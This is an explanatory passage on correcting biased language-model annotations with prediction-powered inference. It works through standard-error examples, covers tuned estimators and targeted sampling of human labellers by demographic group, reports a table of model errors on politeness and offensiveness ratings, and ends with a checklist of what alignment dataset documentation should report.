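Suppose a model marks 62% of 10,000 items as harmful. The researcher draws 200 of the items at random and asks a different person, chosen at random from the population, to label each one. On these 200 items, the model marks 60% as harmful and people mark 48%, so the model is 12 points too high. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 items is 62 − 12 = 50%.

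The standard error depends mainly on how much the model's errors vary:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

If the model and people disagree on 24% of the 200 items, the variance of the errors is 0.24 − 0.12² = 0.2256. The variance of the model's labels is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2256}{200}+\frac{0.2356}{10{,}000}}\approx0.034$$

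or 3.4 points. The 200 human labels alone would give an estimate of 48% with a standard error of 3.5 points. The 10,000 model labels have therefore improved precision by about as much as 17 more human labels would have. If the disagreement rate were 30%, with the same average error, the standard error would be 3.8 points and the researcher would do better to ignore the model.

A tuned version reduces this risk by trusting the model only in part. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which one can also write as the human average plus an adjustment:

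$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda=\bar{y}+\lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{all}}-\bar{f}_{\text{labelled}})$$

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the original estimate (48 + 62 − 60 = 50%), and setting *λ* = 0 gives the human average alone. In the example, the best value of *λ* is about 0.54, which gives an estimate of 49% and lowers the standard error to 3.0 points, as if the researcher had collected 280 human labels instead of 200.

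Tuning helps little when a model's labels correlate only weakly with people's. This was the case for the 5,360 preference comparisons in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), so the tuned method brought only a marginal gain. A method that first selected the comparisons on which the models and people were likely to agree did better. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating sample size. When the model's labels are uninformative, its formulas reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas.

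*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains the correction's strict conditions for non-specialists. The human-labelled items must be drawn at random from the same collection as the rest. If people label only the easy ones, the model's errors look smaller than they are and the correction is too small. The researcher also cannot reuse labels that helped train the model. Similarly, a developer who has tried 20 prompts and kept the one that best fits the 200 human labels needs new labels to measure that prompt's error.

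The labellers need to be representative even when the items are chosen at random. If all 200 labels came from students, the method would give a good estimate only of what students find harmful. The method also corrects only the estimated share of harmful items. A developer who knows that the true share is about 50% still doesn't know which of the items marked "harmful" are mislabelled, so a reward model trained on the original labels would learn their errors.

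### Collecting more labels where the model does worst

The researcher can estimate each group's average by applying the same correction within that group, but a simple random sample may contain very few human labels from the smaller groups. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) deal with this by collecting more human labels from groups whose labels the model predicts badly.

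The method starts with some randomly chosen human labels. A second, simpler model uses these to predict how large the language model's error tends to be for labellers of a given age, gender, race and education. The next batch draws more heavily on the kinds of labeller with large predicted errors, and the process repeats until the budget runs out. Finally, each label gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. If older labellers had a 20% chance and younger ones 5%, their weights would be 5 and 20, which removes the bias from the uneven sampling.

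Every potential labeller needs some chance of being selected, because weighting cannot correct for the absence of people who could never have taken part. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a related correction that remains valid however biased the model is, as long as the selection probabilities are known and never close to zero.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 politeness ratings and 1,000 offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, with a budget of 200 human labels for each task. The table shows GPT-5.2's average error over 20 trials, in percentage points.

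| Method | Politeness, age 50+ | Politeness, all age groups | Offensiveness, age 50+ | Offensiveness, all age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with demographic profiles | 12.9 | 7.0 | 28.4 | 19.7 |
| Model alone, with worked examples | 16.3 | 7.5 | 24.5 | 14.2 |
| Correction with randomly chosen human labels | 13.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Correction with targeted human labels | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

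For offensiveness, either kind of correction was far better than relying on the model. Whether the labels were random or targeted mattered much less. Targeting slightly reduced the error for people over 50, the hardest group to predict, but increased the average error across age groups. Mehrotra and colleagues accept this trade-off and present their method as a way to improve estimates for particular groups.

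The method can also collect too few labels from a group that needs more. On offensiveness, it collected fewer labels from Black labellers than random selection did (6.8 against 9.0 on average), although models often match Black labellers less well than White ones. The method targets large errors of any kind, so it also favours groups whose members disagree with one another, even if the model predicts the group's average correctly. A researcher who already knows which groups matter may do better to set a minimum number of labels for each.

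Questions can differ in difficulty as much as groups do. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) shows that the uncertainty of a corrected survey estimate depends on how badly the model predicts the answers to each question. A study of alignment data could likewise allocate more of its human labels to questions about grief or religion than to questions about travel tips.

Targeted sampling puts more of the work on people whom models represent badly, often members of marginalised groups. Mehrotra and colleagues want researchers to tell participants this and pay them accordingly.

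### What a dataset's documentation should report

Other people can check a claim of representativeness only if the developer publishes enough detail. Eckman and colleagues note that the weights require demographic information about the labellers, while publishing such information can threaten their privacy. Broad categories, such as ten-year age bands, and controlled access to the most detailed records reduce the risk of identifying someone. The documentation should report:

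- **Population:** whom the data should represent, in which country, language and year, and whether the claim concerns averages, distributions or coverage.
- **Prompts and answers:** who or what wrote them, what subjects the instructions excluded, and how often each viewpoint appears among the candidates.
- **Labellers:** how the developer recruited and paid them, their demographics next to census figures, the weights, and any checks for AI use.
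- **Human labels:** every individual label with an anonymous labeller number, including ties and "neither", as well as the rules for removing labels and what changed as a result.
- **Model labels:** which labels came from a model, its exact version, prompt and settings, any demographic profile, and the probabilities as well as the final choice.
- **Sampling:** how the developer chose the items for human labelling, each item's and labeller's chance of selection, and whether any of these labels also helped to choose the model or prompt.
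- **Results:** for each group, the number of people and labels, the distance between model and human labels, the noise floor, the margin set in advance, and human agreement alongside any pass or fail.
- **Gaps:** groups with too few people to test, and groups in which the model failed.
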